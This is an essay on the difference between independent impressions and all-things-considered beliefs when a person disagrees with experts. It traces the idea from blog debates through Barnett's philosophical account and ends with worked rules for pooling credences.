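# Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs when you disagree with experts

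## The distinction between an impression and an all-things-considered belief

Someone who disagrees with experts can hold two answers to the same question. Their independent impression, or impression for short, is the answer they reach through their own reasoning. Their all-things-considered belief is the answer they reach after giving weight to what the experts think.

The philosophy paper *Six Roles for Inclination* (Barnett, 2024) gives a simple example. You work through a mathematics problem and get 3, but the answer at the back of the book is 4. You check your working twice, still get 3, and can't find a mistake. You conclude that you probably made one and that the answer is probably 4. You would bet on 4 if you had to, even though 3 still looks right to you.

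This isn't irrational, and which answer you should give depends on who is asking. A classmate who wants the correct answer needs to hear 4, but a publisher checking the answer key for misprints needs to hear 3, because if every reader who gets 3 reports 4, nobody will find the misprint.

### Definitions

Aird (2021) gives the clearest short definitions in *Independent impressions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Your independent impression about something is roughly what you would believe about it if you didn't adjust for what other people believe and how much you trust their judgment. Your all-things-considered belief can include that adjustment. Aird adds that an impression can draw on other people's reasons, as far as you know them, but not on the mere fact that they believe what they do.

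Suppose the back of the book has a full worked solution, and its second line shows you that you dropped a minus sign. Now you get 4 yourself. The book prompted you to recheck your working, but your impression changed because you saw the mistake. If the book gives only the answer 4, your impression stays the same and only your all-things-considered belief changes. An impression has to be independent only of the experts' verdict, so someone who has read everything they have written and followed their arguments can still have an impression of their own, and a very well-informed one.

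Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs usually come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. A student with the answer key open might have a credence of 0.95 that the answer is 3 based on the working alone, but 0.02 after taking the key into account.

Deference means moving your credence toward another person's because that person holds it, whatever their reasons. Barnett offers a personal example. Large trade deficits strike Barnett as a bad idea for a country, much as debt is for a household. Economists largely agree that such deficits can be beneficial, so Barnett believes that they can, without understanding why. The economists are experts here in the sense that matters: their judgment on this question is more reliable than Barnett's. An epistemic peer, by contrast, is someone about as likely as you to be right, such as a colleague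 with the same training who reads the same X-ray. (Aird speaks of "peer disagreement" more loosely, and includes disagreement with people who know more than you do.)

Barnett also distinguishes core evidence, which bears directly on the question, from testimonial evidence, which consists of other people's opinions about it. The mathematics problem is core evidence, while the answer of 4 at the back of the book is testimonial evidence because it is the opinion of whoever compiled the key. An impression is your own assessment of the core evidence, and an all-things-considered belief is your assessment of all the evidence. On Barnett's more exact account, an impression is a judgment you make with the testimonial evidence set aside, as a juror sets aside a video the court has ruled inadmissible.

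Philosophers disagree about how much testimonial evidence should count when the other person has seen exactly what you have seen. Conciliationists hold that disagreement with a peer or a superior should reduce your confidence. If you see a fracture on an X-ray and your equally good colleague does not, you should both become less sure. Defenders of the steadfast view deny this, and would let the doctor who read the X-ray correctly stay as confident as before. On a strict version of the steadfast view, there would be no gap between an impression and an all-things-considered belief in a case like this one. But steadfast philosophers still need the distinction. Barnett points out that both camps agree you should weigh the opinions of people who have evidence you lack, and experts usually have evidence that a layperson lacks.

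### Where the terms came from

The term "impression," in this sense, came out of an argument about conformity on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog. Hal Finney, a contributor, had defended a position he called philosophical majoritarianism. Robin Hanson's *Challenges of Majoritarianism* quotes the position's main claim, that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgment, and that one should depart from it only for very strong reasons.

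*Conformity Questions* (Finney, 2008) applied this to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people working with the experimenter gave plainly wrong answers before the real subject answered. Each subject faced the false consensus 12 times. A quarter of them never went along with it, only 5% went along every time, and about a third of all answers were wrong. Finney was dismayed that the subjects conformed so little, whereas most people who hear of these results are struck by how much they conformed. He argued that when eight people contradict what you see, they are usually right.

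Readers objected that many of the subjects who conformed had told interviewers afterwards that they still believed their own eyes and went along for social reasons. They had changed what they said but not their credence, so they were not deferring. Another objection was based on an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling out a questionnaire. Of the participants who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups, because each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. One commenter in the thread replied that people in such a room fail to separate what they privately notice from what they believe after taking the consensus into account, and that better words might help. For example, a person could say that they "pre-consensually" notice that the building seems to be on fire.

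That suggestion did not catch on, and on 12 April 2008 another commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion each person had before factoring in everybody else's. Finney (2008) took up the complaint the same day in *Naming beliefs*, and remarked that this kind of belief is arguably the more helpful one to know, for majoritarians and for others. Majoritarians plan to follow the average opinion, so they learn little from people who have already adopted it.

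Finney invited readers to propose a name for the view a person holds before taking others' opinions into account. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Independent impression*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, suggested "independent impression", "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression". Hanson suggested "independent belief" and "first impression". Anna Salamon and some others seconded "independent impression", but there was no clear consensus.

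A year later Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, asked which habits would help accurate beliefs spread through a community and contain inaccurate ones, as hand-washing contains disease. They thought a habit of passing on only what one has checked oneself would be far too restrictive, since anyone can check only a tiny share of what they believe. They preferred Nelson's distinction. If people label their impressions as impressions, a community can use everyone's evidence and still avoid circles in which Ann believes something because Ben does and Ben believes it because Ann does.

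Their definition was narrower than Aird's, however, because they counted as an impression only what rests on evidence one has verified oneself. Hanson objected that evidence can be more or less direct, and asked whether something is an impression or a belief if one person has just looked it up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers looking it up long ago. Another commenter noted that some languages build such distinctions into their grammar. In Eastern Pomo, a Native American language of California, a verb takes one of four endings depending on whether the speaker knows the thing directly, sensed it other than by sight, inferred it or heard it from someone. Hanson's objection has less force against Aird, who asks people to set aside only other people's opinions on the question at hand, not the facts they have looked up. But it still has some force, because an encyclopedia entry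 that answers the question you are asking is also somebody's opinion about it.

The distinction then saw little use until 2017, when Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, relied on it in several posts. In *Impression track records* (2017), Grace explained a belief as the view you would bet on once you accept that at least some people with different impressions are not much less reliable than you. Suppose a friend describes her new project and it sounds hopeless to you, but several other friends who work on similar projects are excited about it. Your impression is that the project is unpromising, but your belief may be that it is promising. Grace added that another person's view can enter your impression if it actually changes what seems true to you. Aird is stricter, and would attribute the change to deference if your friends' excitement alone made the project look better to you, without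 your learning why they were excited.

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, made the same distinction in the same year using different terms. Someone might say that their credence in a claim is 0.8 "by my lights", but that their actual credence is 0.6 after accounting for their peers' views. Claire Zabel pointed out in a comment on the essay that these were the impressions and beliefs others had been discussing. Aird claimed no originality for the September 2021 post, which was meant as something short to link to.

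Philosophers who work on disagreement independently reached much the same idea. Barnett calls it an "inclination", because a person can be inclined toward an answer and still have to decide whether to trust that inclination. Barnett lists several earlier names for similar attitudes. Sliwa and Horowitz wrote of a "first-order attitude", Skipper and Steglich-Petersen of a "first-order judgment" and Worsnip of a "personal take". Bloggers and academic philosophers both lacked a word for the idea, which is some evidence that ordinary talk of what a person "thinks" doesn't distinguish an impression from an all-things-considered belief.

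### Aird's norms

Along with the definitions, Aird advised people to keep track of their impressions separately from their all-things-considered beliefs. Aird also advised them to be willing to report an impression even when they know that people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two they are reporting, but to base decisions on their all-things-considered beliefs.

The post's example concerns existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Aird's impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might well be more likely than extinction and that such outcomes deserved more attention than they got. Few of the people who had thought hard about existential risks seemed to agree. So Aird moved partway toward their view and based choices about research and career on the resulting belief, while still sometimes reporting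 the original impression.

One reason to report an independent impression is to avoid information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so that later choices add no information. Suppose two diners choose one of two empty restaurants more or less at random. A third has heard good things about the other restaurant but joins them anyway. From then on, a passer-by learns nothing about the food from the size of the crowd. If the third diner had stated her impression before sitting down, the passer-by would have had some evidence. Aird feared that a community without this habit would end up with beliefs that are too certain and too similar.

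The advice about decisions has a different basis. When you act, you want the answer most likely to be right, and it would be odd to ignore evidence just because it consists of other people's opinions. So the student who must write down one answer should write 4.

### Inside and outside views

This distinction differs from the better-known one between the inside view and the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case, while taking the outside view means reasoning from a base rate, or how similar cases have turned out. Lewis makes the two distinctions easier to confuse by describing the credence one has by one's own lights as one's personal "inside view", and a commenter on Aird's post proposed renaming impressions and all-things-considered beliefs "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs".

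Aird almost liked the proposal but rejected it, for good reasons. An impression can rest on an outside view. Suppose you want to know whether a new railway line will open on time, and you find that 80 of the last 100 such lines opened late. You conclude that this one will probably be late too. That is a pure outside view, and it is also an independent impression, because you haven't consulted anyone's opinion about this railway. Now suppose the chief engineer, who knows every bridge and tunnel on the route, expects the line to open on time. If you move toward her estimate because it is hers, you are deferring to an inside view.

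Aird also worried that the phrase "outside belief" suggests a belief formed only from other people's opinions. An all-things-considered belief takes your own impression into account too. If you defer only partly to the engineer, the 80 late railways still affect your final answer.

### What the norms leave open

Aird's advice assumes that people can keep their impressions separate from their all-things-considered beliefs, and some readers doubted it. One commenter expected the two to blend as people absorb opinions they had only deferred to and forget that they never examined them. Another thought the separation hard to sustain for long, and advised people whose main contribution is their opinions to attend mostly to direct evidence and to some extent ignore what others think, which would make their own decisions worse but their opinions more useful to others. A reader of Grace's post argued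 that any first estimate already includes beliefs picked up from other people on related questions, and that a person who thinks "20%, but I expect you to say 60%, so I'll say 40%" has mixed in the other opinion before hearing it.

Aird also did not say how far to move toward the experts, which one commenter regretted. Lewis's extreme answer is that you should give no more weight to something seeming true to you than to it seeming true to someone else.

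When there is room for only one answer, Lewis thinks it is usually more helpful to make the impression public, while Aird thinks the choice depends on the context. This matters in practice when the speaker is famous, as with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has given two different figures for the danger from AI.

The advice about decisions met the most resistance. A commenter on Aird's post argued that people should often let their impressions guide their research and careers. If they all did, the spread of their work would roughly match the spread of their impressions, which is a decent first guess at what the community as a whole should believe. If they all acted on the same all-things-considered belief, too many might work on the most popular scenario. The commenter added that people know their own views in more detail than borrowed ones, so they are less likely to misapply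 their own, and that they work harder on what makes sense to them.

Aird accepted the points about detail and motivation but disagreed with the one about the spread of work, mainly because people differ in what they are good at. Suppose Alice's impression is that X matters most and Bob's is that Y does, but Alice is much better suited to working on Y. If they trust each other's judgment, they may both think it best for Alice to work on Y and Bob on X. People can also act on their all-things-considered beliefs without crowding into the same work, provided they remember how uncertain those beliefs are. Another participant replied that people would also need to know where others are already putting their effort.

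I think Aird has the better of this exchange so far as belief is concerned.

The commenter's case is about how a group should divide its labour, and it isn't a reason for anyone to think their own impression more likely to be true. But it does show that the best thing to work on can differ from what the most probable view would suggest, and very high stakes might widen the difference. A researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 on her own reasoning, then lower it to 0.05 after weighing the opinions of people she trusts. Aird would have her plan on 0.05. She may wonder whether a catastrophe of that size would justify acting on the 0.3 anyway, or whether 0.05 is already enough to settle what she should do.

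## What kind of mental state an independent impression is

It isn't obvious what attitude the researcher who settles on 0.05 has toward her independent impression that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.3. She doesn't believe it, and she wouldn't bet at those odds. But she isn't merely entertaining it for the sake of argument, because she keeps arriving at it when she thinks the question through herself.

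Barnett approaches the question in *Six Roles for Inclination* through Ash, who plays on a five-person logic team. Ash works through a problem with two possible answers, p and not-p, and gets p. Then she steals a look at the paper of Violet, the team's star, who has got not-p. Violet's record is better than hers, so Ash concludes that the answer is probably not-p. When she goes back over the problem, though, she still gets p. Her impression is p and her all-things-considered belief is not-p. (She may even have reason to vote for p, since a team can do better when its members don't copy their best player.)

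### Ordinary beliefs that come close

Ash can have the impression that p without believing that the problem, taken by itself, supports p. A logic problem supports whichever answer is correct, and Violet's answer is more likely to be correct than hers, so Ash should believe that the problem probably supports not-p. She can accept this reasoning and still get p when she tries the problem. This counts against the simplest suggestion, that her impression is a belief about the evidence.

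The argument is clearest in logic, where the evidence settles the answer, but it also applies to subjects where the evidence is less conclusive. If a better radiologist sees no fracture where you see one, you have reason to doubt that the X-ray even shows a fracture.

An impression can also differ from your first opinion. Suppose Ash sees Violet's answer, not-p, before reading the problem, and so starts out confident of not-p. She then works through the problem and, to her surprise, gets p. Her impression is p, even though her first opinion was not-p.

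A more promising idea, which is roughly how Finney described it, is that your impression is what you would believe if you didn't have other people's opinions to go on. Barnett objects with the example of Ash, who always looks at her teammates' answers unless she is the only one present, in which case she panics and comes up with nothing. Suppose her teammates are present today, and she has just worked through the problem and got p. If she didn't have their answers, she would be alone and so would have no answer. The test therefore implies that she has no impression today, even though she has worked out an answer.

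Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019) borrows a similar case about a man named Ivan, who becomes severely irrational whenever he believes that spiders are nearby but can calmly suppose that they are. What Ivan thinks while supposing this may be very different from what he would think if he believed it. These cases are contrived, but there are ordinary ones too. Suppose someone took up economics only because economists contradicted her. If they had said nothing, she would have had no considered view of trade deficits.

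Aird's definition in *Independent impressions* is also about what you would believe, but it holds up better because not adjusting for others' opinions can mean knowing them and not using them. Read that way, it is close to Barnett's own answer.

Adding to the simpler version that the imagined Ash reasons perfectly gets rid of the panic, but the proposal still fails for the same reason as the first one. A perfect reasoner with only the problem in front of her gets the correct answer, whatever it is, and Ash thinks the correct answer is probably not-p.

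### A judgment with testimony set aside

Barnett concludes that an impression is a conditional judgment, meaning a judgment based on evidence that differs from what you actually have. Most conditional judgments add to your evidence, as when you suppose that Harris wins Ohio and judge that she will win the presidency. An impression instead leaves out some of the evidence you have, as when Ash judges that p, setting Violet's answer aside.

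Barnett makes this more exact by borrowing the admittedly crude theory that a belief is a disposition to bet. On that theory, a conditional belief is a disposition to take a conditional bet, where money changes hands only if the condition is met. Ash's impression is then her disposition to take a bet on p that applies only if she loses the evidence of Violet's answer. She has this disposition now, sitting next to Violet, so it doesn't matter that she would panic if she were alone.

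It is hard to say what losing evidence amounts to, but a numerical example helps. Suppose, as Barnett does, that Violet gets 90% of such problems right and Ash 75%, and that their errors are independent. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, Ash's own result makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of p. Violet's result multiplies those odds by 1/9, which leaves 1 to 3, so Ash's credence in p should be 0.25.

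When Ash sets Violet's answer aside, she wants the credence she would have without using either possible answer as evidence, which is 0.75. Supposing that Violet had answered differently would give a different result. There are only two answers, so Violet would have written p instead of not-p. The odds would then be 27 to 1, and Ash's credence would be about 0.96. Probability theory has no rule for giving up evidence that is as standard as its rule for taking account of new evidence.

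Philosophers of science met the same gap in the problem of old evidence. On a common account, evidence supports a theory if learning it would raise the theory's probability. But a fact that everybody already knows has a probability of 1, so considering it again can't raise the theory's probability, even though long-known facts plainly can support a theory. The natural repair is to ask how far the theory's probability would fall if we didn't know the fact, which requires some account of how to judge with evidence removed. Michael Titelbaum, in a textbook that Barnett cites, proposes that rational people should respect their conditional probabilities whether they gain evidence or lose it. Barnett admits that an exact account may have to wait for a better theory of what beliefs are.

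This seems a tolerable problem. In the simple case, Ash can undo Violet's influence by multiplying her odds by nine, which returns them to 3 to 1. The method fails when Ash doesn't know how far Violet's answer moved her, or when that answer has also changed her mind about other things.

### When disagreement changes an impression

Barnett's Tautology case is of this second kind. The team must say whether p is a tautology. Ash draws up a truth table and finds that p is true on every line. She remembers that "tautology" means a logical truth, so she answers yes. Then she sees that Violet has answered no. Ash trusts her truth table more than her memory for words, so she decides that "tautology" probably means a contradiction.

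Barnett thinks Ash's impression hasn't changed, even though she can now run through the reasoning herself and conclude that p is not a tautology. Her only reason for her new view of the word is Violet's answer. When she sets that answer aside, she must also set aside whatever rested on it, which leaves only her original recollection.

In Double-checking, Violet's answer leads Ash to recheck her work, and Ash finds a mistake and gets not-p. This time her impression has changed, as it does for the student who spots the dropped minus sign, and her reasons for not-p would be just as good without Violet's answer.

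So the test is what you would cite in support of your new view, not how you came to it. This is hard to apply to yourself if, as one of Aird's readers expected, people forget which opinions they never examined. A view built on those opinions can feel entirely like your own reasoning, as Ash's revised answer would.

### How much an impression should count

Barnett's account describes what an impression is but doesn't settle how much weight it should have in your final belief. Two other ways of thinking about impressions are relevant to that question.

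One account treats an impression as a seeming. In one visual illusion, two regions of a picture are the same shade of grey but look different, even after you have checked that they match. Barnett compares this with the case of Basil, who solves a logic problem and then learns that she had taken a drug that makes people get such problems wrong at least half the time. When she rereads the problem, it still seems to her to imply p, but she suspends judgment.

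According to phenomenal conservatism, a view associated with the philosopher Michael Huemer, if it seems to you that p and you have no reason to doubt it, you have at least some justification for believing p. You don't first need a record showing that your seemings are reliable. So Ash has some reason to believe p simply because p seems right to her, and Violet's answer counts as a reason to doubt it.

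That gives an impression some initial justification, but it may not count for much against expert opinion. Huemer also argued, in a 2005 paper that Barnett discusses, that thinking for yourself is usually less accurate than deferring to the appropriate experts, and that teachers should not generally encourage independent thinking. The two positions are consistent, because a seeming can justify a belief when nothing else bears on the matter and count for little once you know what specialists think.

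Disagreement between equals is harder for this approach to handle. If my seeming justifies my belief and yours justifies yours, it isn't clear why either of us should change our mind. Michael Bergmann holds a related view, that intuitions about knowledge and justification are themselves evidence against scepticism. Smith raises a similar worry about it in *Intuitionist Anti-Skepticism, Evidence, and Disagreement*, arguing that it has undesirable implications for cases of disagreement.

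A person can also make a conditional judgment without having the matching seeming. After setting aside the video, Barnett's juror may judge that the remaining evidence favours innocence, even though it doesn't seem to her at all that the defendant is innocent. Barnett thinks impressions usually do come with a seeming, because of what they set aside. The video bears on the crime itself, whereas Violet's answer and the news about Basil's drug only cast doubt on a piece of reasoning, which the person can still run through again. Basil would have plenty to say in defence of p, but if asked to defend not-p, she might feel that she was trying to trick her audience.

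The other approach treats your impression like an instrument reading. You treat another person as a thermometer when you use their beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White asks whether you should treat yourself the same way. If so, it seems you can't reasonably trust your own convictions over someone else's unless you already had reason to think you were more reliable. White suggests on probabilistic grounds that this problem may be less bad than it looks.

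On this view, your impression gets as much weight as its track record warrants, and no extra weight for being yours. In the calculation above, for example, Violet's answer alone would put the probability of p at 0.10, and Ash's own result raises it to 0.25. If Ash and Violet were equally reliable, the probability would be 0.5.

In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) identifies and rejects an assumption behind this approach. Suppose Ash judges that p because of some evidence, E, and let J be the fact that she made that judgment. Anyone else who trusts Ash would treat J as a reason to believe p. But if Ash herself counts both E and J, she seems to count the same thing twice, since she made the judgment only because of E. So perhaps she should count just one of them.

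Weatherson explains the choice using an idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. One fact screens off another when the second makes no further difference once you have the first. A suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If you already know that the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing. In symbols, C screens off B as evidence for A when Pr(A | B) > Pr(A) but Pr(A | B and C) = Pr(A | C). Weatherson attacks the assumption that J screens off E, which would mean that once you have made a judgment, the evidence behind it no longer counts separately.

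The assumption matters most for the Equal Weight View, a strong form of conciliationism on which a peer's judgment should count for as much as your own. Suppose you judge that p on the basis of E, and a peer with the same evidence judges that not-p. If only the two judgments count, they cancel out and your credence in p should be 0.5. But Weatherson argues that if E still counts, it favours p even after the judgments cancel out. You may need to be less confident in p than before, but your credence needn't fall to 0.5.

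The problem is that your peer will think E breaks the tie the other way. Weatherson's argument applies only to someone whose original judgment was rational, and neither of you can immediately tell which of you that is. Weatherson accepts the consequence that what you should believe can differ from what you should believe you should believe.

Weatherson uses an ethical example to make this easier to accept. Brilliant Kantian professors have given Frances excellent reasons to think that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe asks her where her flatmate is. Weatherson holds that Frances should lie, because her professors are mistaken, but that she should also believe she is doing wrong, because she has no good answer to them. Readers who find this unacceptable will probably object to the parallel claim about belief too.

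On the other hand, relying only on your judgment can throw away good evidence. Suppose nine experts assure you that p, and you come to agree. You also know that your judgments on such matters tend to be wrong, even after you take advice. If your judgment screens off the evidence behind it, the experts' testimony no longer counts. Your only remaining evidence is that you judged p to be true, which, given your record, counts against p. Weatherson thinks you may go on believing p in such a case, and that seems right. The example concerns a final judgment rather than an impression, but it shows that the assumption can't always hold.

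Treating your own mind as an instrument is also hard when the question is one of logic. If p is a logical truth, the standard rules of probability assign it 1 whatever Violet wrote, so they rule out Ash's 0.25. Miriam Schoenfield argues in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* that a thoroughgoing version of the approach can't coherently account for losing confidence in this way when the doubt is about what rationality itself requires.

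The instrument view is still the most useful of these for someone deciding how far to trust her own impression. On that view, Ash should compare two track records, which she can do. Weatherson's tie-breaker helps her only if she has read the evidence correctly, which is what she is trying to find out.

### Where the boundary lies

Hanson (2009), in *Comment on 'The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice'*, asked where an impression ends and a belief begins, and the question applies to much more than his encyclopedia example. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can verify by experiment even a small fraction of what they count as knowledge. Even Ash's recollection that a tautology is a logical truth presumably came from a teacher or a textbook. If an impression can't rest on anyone's word, Ash has no impression about whether p is a tautology, and hardly anyone has an impression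 about anything.

The best reply is to draw the line according to the question at issue, as Barnett and Aird both do, regardless of how many people the information has passed through. The author of Ash's textbook had no view about today's problem, so what Ash learned from it is part of her core evidence.

How Ash learns something can therefore determine whether it counts as core evidence. If Violet had told Ash over lunch that "tautology" means a contradiction, without mentioning the problem, that would have counted and changed Ash's impression, but it doesn't count when Ash infers the same thing from Violet's answer. The difference makes sense if you ask for Ash's impression to learn something you haven't already learned from Violet's answer.

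Barnett raises a harder case, in which a historian thinks that a certain thinker believed p, partly because the thinker's contemporaries thought so. Their opinions are about the very question she is asking, but surely she may use them, particularly since they may have talked to him. Barnett concedes that, at least in the history of philosophy, one shouldn't always set testimonial evidence aside.

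A natural amendment is to define an impression relative to a group of people as well as to a question. The historian's colleagues want to weigh her view alongside their own, so she should leave out what they think. The contemporaries are not part of that exchange, and what they thought is data for everyone in it.

Hanson is still right that independence comes in degrees. Two students who learned logic from the same faulty textbook can form their impressions in separate rooms and make the same mistake. Barnett grants that people's impressions can be correlated and that anyone combining them has to allow for this. So for a given question and group, the line between what counts as an independent impression and what doesn't can be fairly sharp, but two impressions that count may still not be independent of each other.

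Evidence about your own reliability raises a similar problem. Ash based her 0.75 on her track record, but she might be nearly certain if she looked only at her proof. Barnett considers setting aside all such evidence but decides against it. Someone on an admissions committee who learns that she tends to overrate male applicants should correct for that when she forms her own view of a candidate.

Barnett would set aside expected disagreement as well as actual disagreement. In one example, a philosopher named Erika thinks of a question nobody has discussed, and p seems right to her. But she is sure that philosophers she respects will disagree about it, so she divides her confidence among the possible answers in advance. If everyone did this, no one would have a definite view to contribute. Correcting for a personal bias is different, because it makes the individual more accurate without pushing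 everyone toward the same answer. Barnett offers no exact rule for what to set aside, and thinks there may be cases where either choice is acceptable.

### Irrational impressions and disagreement after conciliation

Barnett thinks that impressions, unlike thermometer readings, can be irrational as well as wrong. Suppose Ash and her equally competent friend Jet work on a hard problem. Ash gets q by flawless reasoning, and Jet makes a mistake and gets not-q. After comparing answers, both have a credence of 0.5 in q. If you looked only at their credences, you would say that they were equally rational.

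But suppose each then learns that the other guessed at random. Ash would go back to believing q, which is correct, and Jet would go back to believing not-q because of the same mistake. Jet has had that disposition all along, and Barnett counts it as irrational. This standard is strict, since it makes every slip in a proof a failure of rationality, even though a slip on a hard problem is nothing to be ashamed of. Still, something is wrong with Jet's thinking that is not apparent from his sensible credence of 0.5.

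Agreement doesn't correct such a fault. Weatherson imagines two peers who make the same irrational judgment from the same evidence. If each simply gave the other's view equal weight, both would keep their judgment, and it would seem rational. Weatherson calls this laundering and argues that the Equal Weight View needs some restriction to prevent it.

Conversely, a person can have an excellent impression and good reason not to believe it. In another of Barnett's examples, Ash correctly explains why a species of cicada emerges every 13 years. Its predators tend to appear every two, three or four years, and a cycle whose length is a prime number seldom coincides with theirs. But Violet tells her there is an even better explanation, without saying what it is, and Ash suspends judgment. Barnett suggests that Ash may still have a kind of understanding, since she could probably explain and defend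 the correct theory if she tried.

*Six Roles for Inclination* discusses a worry raised by the philosopher Adam Elga. If you have 99 peers on some question, it seems that your own careful thinking should count for only a hundredth of your final view, and you might as well conduct a poll. Barnett answers that your thinking doesn't disappear when you decline to rely on it, and that you can still do it well or badly. But that doesn't make it count for more than a hundredth of your final view, so Elga's complaint about its weight still stands.

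After Ash and Jet have both moved to 0.5, q still seems right to Ash and not-q to Jet, and they would argue for different answers if they went back to the problem. It is harder to say what they still disagree about. They don't disagree about q, since they would accept the same bets on it. They needn't disagree about what the problem supports either, because each has as much reason to doubt their own reading of it as to doubt their answer. If an impression were a belief about the evidence, they would therefore have nothing left to disagree about. On Barnett's account, they still differ in their conditional judgments. If they were offered a bet that takes effect only if they lose the evidence of each other's answers, Ash would bet on q and Jet against it.

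## How an impression is combined with expert opinion

Ash went from an impression of 0.75 to a credence of 0.25 by multiplying her odds by Violet's. Other ways of combining the same two numbers can give quite different answers.

Whichever rule you choose, you follow four steps. First, you state your impression as a number. Second, you estimate how reliable you and the other people are on this question. Third, you allow for how much you all share information and tend to make the same mistakes. Finally, you pool the numbers, which is only arithmetic once you have made the judgments in the second and third steps.

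### Judging who is reliable

You shouldn't judge how reliable people are by whether they agree with you. Christensen (2014) illustrates this in *Disagreement and Public Controversy* with a restaurant bill. You and a friend have split bills in your heads for years. When your answers differed, you checked them with a calculator, and each of you was right equally often. Tonight you get $43 each and she gets $45. You can't reason that the answer is $43 and so she must have made a mistake, because her answer gives you reason to doubt your calculation.

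You can still discount some people's opinions. Suppose that at a music contest you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man next to you thinks the opposite. Then you learn he is Aksel's father. Your belief that parents overrate their children doesn't depend on what you thought of the two performances, so you may use it to give his opinion less weight.

Christensen concludes from these cases that you should judge everyone's credentials independently of the reasoning in dispute. You should then lose confidence to the extent that you have good reason to think those who disagree are well informed and likely to have reasoned correctly. You don't have to lose confidence merely because you can't find neutral grounds for dismissing them. For example, some people who deny evolution hold that ancient texts overrule science. Someone who accepts evolution can stay confident, because they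 share no standard with these people that would give them reason to trust their judgment on the question.

People could abuse that part of the rule. The more of an expert's outlook you reject, the fewer neutral reasons you have left to respect the expert, so a person with sweeping doubts about a field could end up deferring to it less than someone with one narrow objection.

Very high confidence can sometimes justify keeping your belief when someone disagrees. Suppose you have eaten at the same restaurant for years, and a friend who is also a regular insists that it is on a different street. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that you may conclude something is wrong with your friend, because you know that you are rested, sober and sincere, and you know less about her. Christensen replies that this reasoning seldom helps against a group. If ten professors disagree with you and nine agree,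 you would have to suppose that all ten were drunk, joking or unwell and that none of the nine was.

It also matters how much people's opinions overlap, because people who have read the same papers may repeat the same mistake. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, suggest reducing the weights to allow for this. If you think five people's overlapping opinions provide as much evidence as three independent ones, you give each person three-fifths of the normal weight. They offer no general way to work out how many independent opinions a group's opinions are equivalent to. It also helps to ask people for their impressions, since if someone has already moved toward a colleague's opinion, including both counts the colleague's opinion twice.

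### Two ways to average

The simplest pooling rule is linear averaging. You multiply each person's credence by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and add the results:

pooled credence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Lewis gives the example of Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. Adam's credence that a certain tree is an oak is 0.8, and Beatrice's is 0.4. With equal weights, the linear average is 0.60.

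The other common rule averages log-odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds of pooled credence = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

Adam's odds are 4 to 1, so his log-odds are 1.39. Beatrice's odds are 2 to 3, so her log-odds are −0.41. The average is 0.49, which converts to odds of about 1.63 to 1 and a credence of about 0.62.

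The choice between linear and log-odds averaging makes little difference for Adam and Beatrice, but a large one when someone reports a small probability. Suppose your impression is 50%, the experts say 5%, and you give yourself a weight of one fifth. Linear averaging gives 14%, with 10 points from you and 4 from the experts. In log-odds, your impression is 0 and the experts' estimate is −2.94, so the weighted average is −2.36, or about 8.7%. If the experts say 0.1% instead, the linear average is still about 10%, but the log-odds average falls to 0.4%.

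Linear averaging can't give a result below your own probability multiplied by its weight, which here is 10%, however low the experts' probability is. Averaging log-odds can instead be too sensitive to a very low probability. If one person with any weight reports a probability of exactly 0, the pooled probability is 0 whatever everyone else thinks.

The averaging rule also affects how modest a person seems. Take the researcher who lowered her credence in an AI catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.05, and suppose the people she trusts put it at 0.02. She gave her own view a weight of about 11% if she averaged linearly, or about 31% if she averaged log-odds.

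Linear averaging makes sense if you think either you or the experts have the right model and you don't know which. There is then a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 50% and a four-in-five chance that it is 5%, which averages to 14%. Averaging log-odds fits better if you think everyone is making a noisy estimate of the same quantity, and each estimate is about as likely to be too high by a factor of three as too low by the same factor.

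Easwaran and colleagues find several faults with linear averaging. One is that the order in which you meet people can change your answer. If you start at 0.3, average with someone at 0.5 and then average the result with someone at 0.8, you end at 0.6. If you meet them in reverse order, you end at 0.525. You can avoid this by averaging all three numbers at once, which gives 0.533, but then you have to remember how many people have contributed to each of your opinions.

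They also object that linear averaging can treat events as connected when nobody believes they are. Suppose two people are about to see two coins flipped. One thinks each coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, the other thinks 2/3, and both think the flips are independent. If you average their credences for the four possible outcomes, your credence that the second coin will land heads is 1/2, but it rises to 5/9 once you see the first land heads. This may not be a fault. If you are unsure which of the two people is right, a head is some evidence for the one who thought heads more likely, and your credence should then be 5/9.

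### Another person's credence as evidence

The Bayesian alternative is to treat someone's credence like any other evidence. You estimate how many times more likely they would be to report that number if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiply your odds by that ratio. Easwaran and colleagues accept this as the correct standard but doubt that people can often meet it. If you have just met a professor, for example, you have no prior opinion about how likely she was to report a credence of 0.7. With two peers who report credences in steps of 0.1 on two related claims, you would need opinions about more than 300,000 possibilities.

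Their shortcut, which they call Upco, is to multiply your odds by the other person's odds. If your credence is p and theirs is q, your new credence is:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

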